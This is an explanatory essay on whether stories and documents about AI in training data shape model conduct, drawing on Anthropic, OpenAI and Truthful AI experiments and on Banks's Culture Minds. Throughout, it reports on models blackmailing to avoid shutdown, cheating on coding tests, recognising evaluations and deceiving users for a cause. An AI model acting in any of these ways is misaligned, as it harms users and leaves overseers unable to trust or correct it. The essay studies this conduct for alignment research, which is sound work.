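A successful treatment doesn't prove what caused the problem. Aspirin can relieve a headache that wasn't caused by a lack of aspirin. When Anthropic announced the research, it blamed the blackmail on internet text that portrays AI as evil and eager to preserve itself. *Anthropic's focus on hyperstition* offers other explanations that fit the same results. Claude might have copied the many humans who blackmail each other in fiction, or reinforcement learning might have given it a weak desire for power.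 In either case, many good examples could have outweighed the tendency to blackmail. A commenter replied that the experiments at least make Anthropic's explanation plausible, because they show that text from early training still affects a model after later training. That is fair, but it supports a weaker claim than the one Anthropic made.

The same essay objects that blaming fiction shifts responsibility from AI companies to writers. Most of those writers didn't know that anyone would train a machine on their work. A company that thinks *The Terminator* is harmful to train on can leave it out of the training data.

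### When the effect fades

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, describes a less encouraging experiment. The researchers started with three copies of a model about the size of o4-mini, a commercial reasoning model from 2025. They trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about good AI, another on the same number about bad AI, and the third on neither. They then trained all three to reason through problems in mathematics, coding and other subjects, without any safety training.

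On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the copies ranked in the expected order, though the gaps were smaller. In more realistic conversations, the copy trained on text about good AI and the copy trained on text about bad AI scored about the same on most tests. When the models worked as agents, for example on coding problems they could pass only by cheating, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly.

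In the blackmail test, the copy that had read about good AI did best, but the copy that had read about bad AI also did better than the one that had read about neither. The researchers suggest that the documents may work by drawing a model's attention to the subject of AI misconduct. If so, the AI in the story needn't be a good role model. Anthropic's first experiment with stories can't rule this out, because it compared a model that had read stories about good AI only with one that hadn't, and included no model that had read stories about bad AI.

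The two companies' results don't necessarily conflict. Anthropic's documents described the character of a particular assistant, and its later training rewarded harmless behaviour. OpenAI used documents about AIs in general, followed by training that rewarded only correct answers. The effect of a few good examples may last longer when later training reinforces it.

### What a model might learn from a Mind

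*Story Imprinting* (2026), from the research group Truthful AI, gives a reason to be careful about which characters appear in a model's training data. The researchers trained GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 short stories about people giving advice. In 100 of them, a helpful character is insulted and then gives subtly harmful advice in a friendly tone. The trained model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with a rude user and in none with a polite user. A model trained only on the harmless stories gave harmful advice in 0.9% of conversations with a rude user.

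Models also picked up attitudes that no character stated. In another set of stories, the characters gave good advice about spreadsheets, and the narrator's descriptions of their body language suggested whether they liked spreadsheets. A model given stories in which the characters seemed to enjoy spreadsheets chose a spreadsheet task over comforting someone 66% of the time. When the characters seemed to dislike spreadsheets, the figure was 16%.

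Models copied the characters who resembled them most. When helpful characters had one odd habit and dismissive characters had another, the model showed the helpful characters' habit in about half of conversations and the dismissive characters' in about a tenth. In early tests, whether the characters were humans or AIs made little difference.

The Terminator is neither helpful nor polite, so he may be a less dangerous influence than people fear. HAL 9000 is more worrying, because he is courteous and useful until the astronauts plan to disconnect him. The Minds are helpful, knowledgeable and charming, so a model might learn a lot from them. But some of them deceive people when they think the cause is important enough, and a model could learn to be kind in ordinary conversation and manipulative when it judged that the stakes were high. Banks's narrators are often fond of the Minds, and a model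 might learn to approve of them too.

None of these experiments used Banks's novels, and the books may be too small a part of a model's training data to matter. If the ten Culture books average 150,000 words, they total 1.5 million words, or 0.00015% of a training set of a trillion words. That is about 1/6,700 of the share that Tice and colleagues gave to their documents. Reviews, quotations and arguments about the Culture would add to this. *Story Imprinting* shows that a small number of stories can have a large effect, but those stories came at the end of training, when there was little other text to dilute them. When the researchers mixed stories with more ordinary text, some effects survived and others became much weaker.

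Researchers could find out more with a fairly inexpensive experiment. They could train copies of one model on the Culture novels, versions in which the Minds always ask permission, or unrelated novels of the same length, then test whether each copy would deceive a user for a good cause. Even a clear result would apply only to training that concentrates on Banks's novels, not to ordinary training data that includes a few copies of them.

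### Better behaviour and better motives

A model may behave better in tests because it has become kinder, or only because it has learned how a kind AI is supposed to behave. OpenAI's researchers also warn that documents about AI misconduct could make a model better at recognising tests, which would raise its scores without improving its conduct elsewhere. It is especially easy for a model to do well on Tice and colleagues' questions without having become kinder, since it only has to pick the more admirable of two answers.

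Anthropic found some evidence that a model can learn about a character without fully adopting it. After training on documents about the constitution, models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked "what do you think". The gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5.

*Anthropic's focus on hyperstition* argues that a good character is a weak basis for safety anyway, because models learn to switch between millions of characters and users often talk them out of the one they are meant to play. The essay also argues that a superintelligent AI wouldn't need a story to discover that power is useful, just as a coding model can work out that changing a test is an easy way to pass it. This is a good argument against trying to keep dangerous ideas from a model, but a less convincing one against good stories, because a model can know how to cheat without being inclined to.

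To learn whether stories change a model's inclinations, researchers would need to test it where it has a real opportunity to misbehave and no sign that it is being tested. A model trained on a lot of Banks might be particularly hard to judge, because it could talk like a benevolent Mind without sharing the Mind's concern for people.
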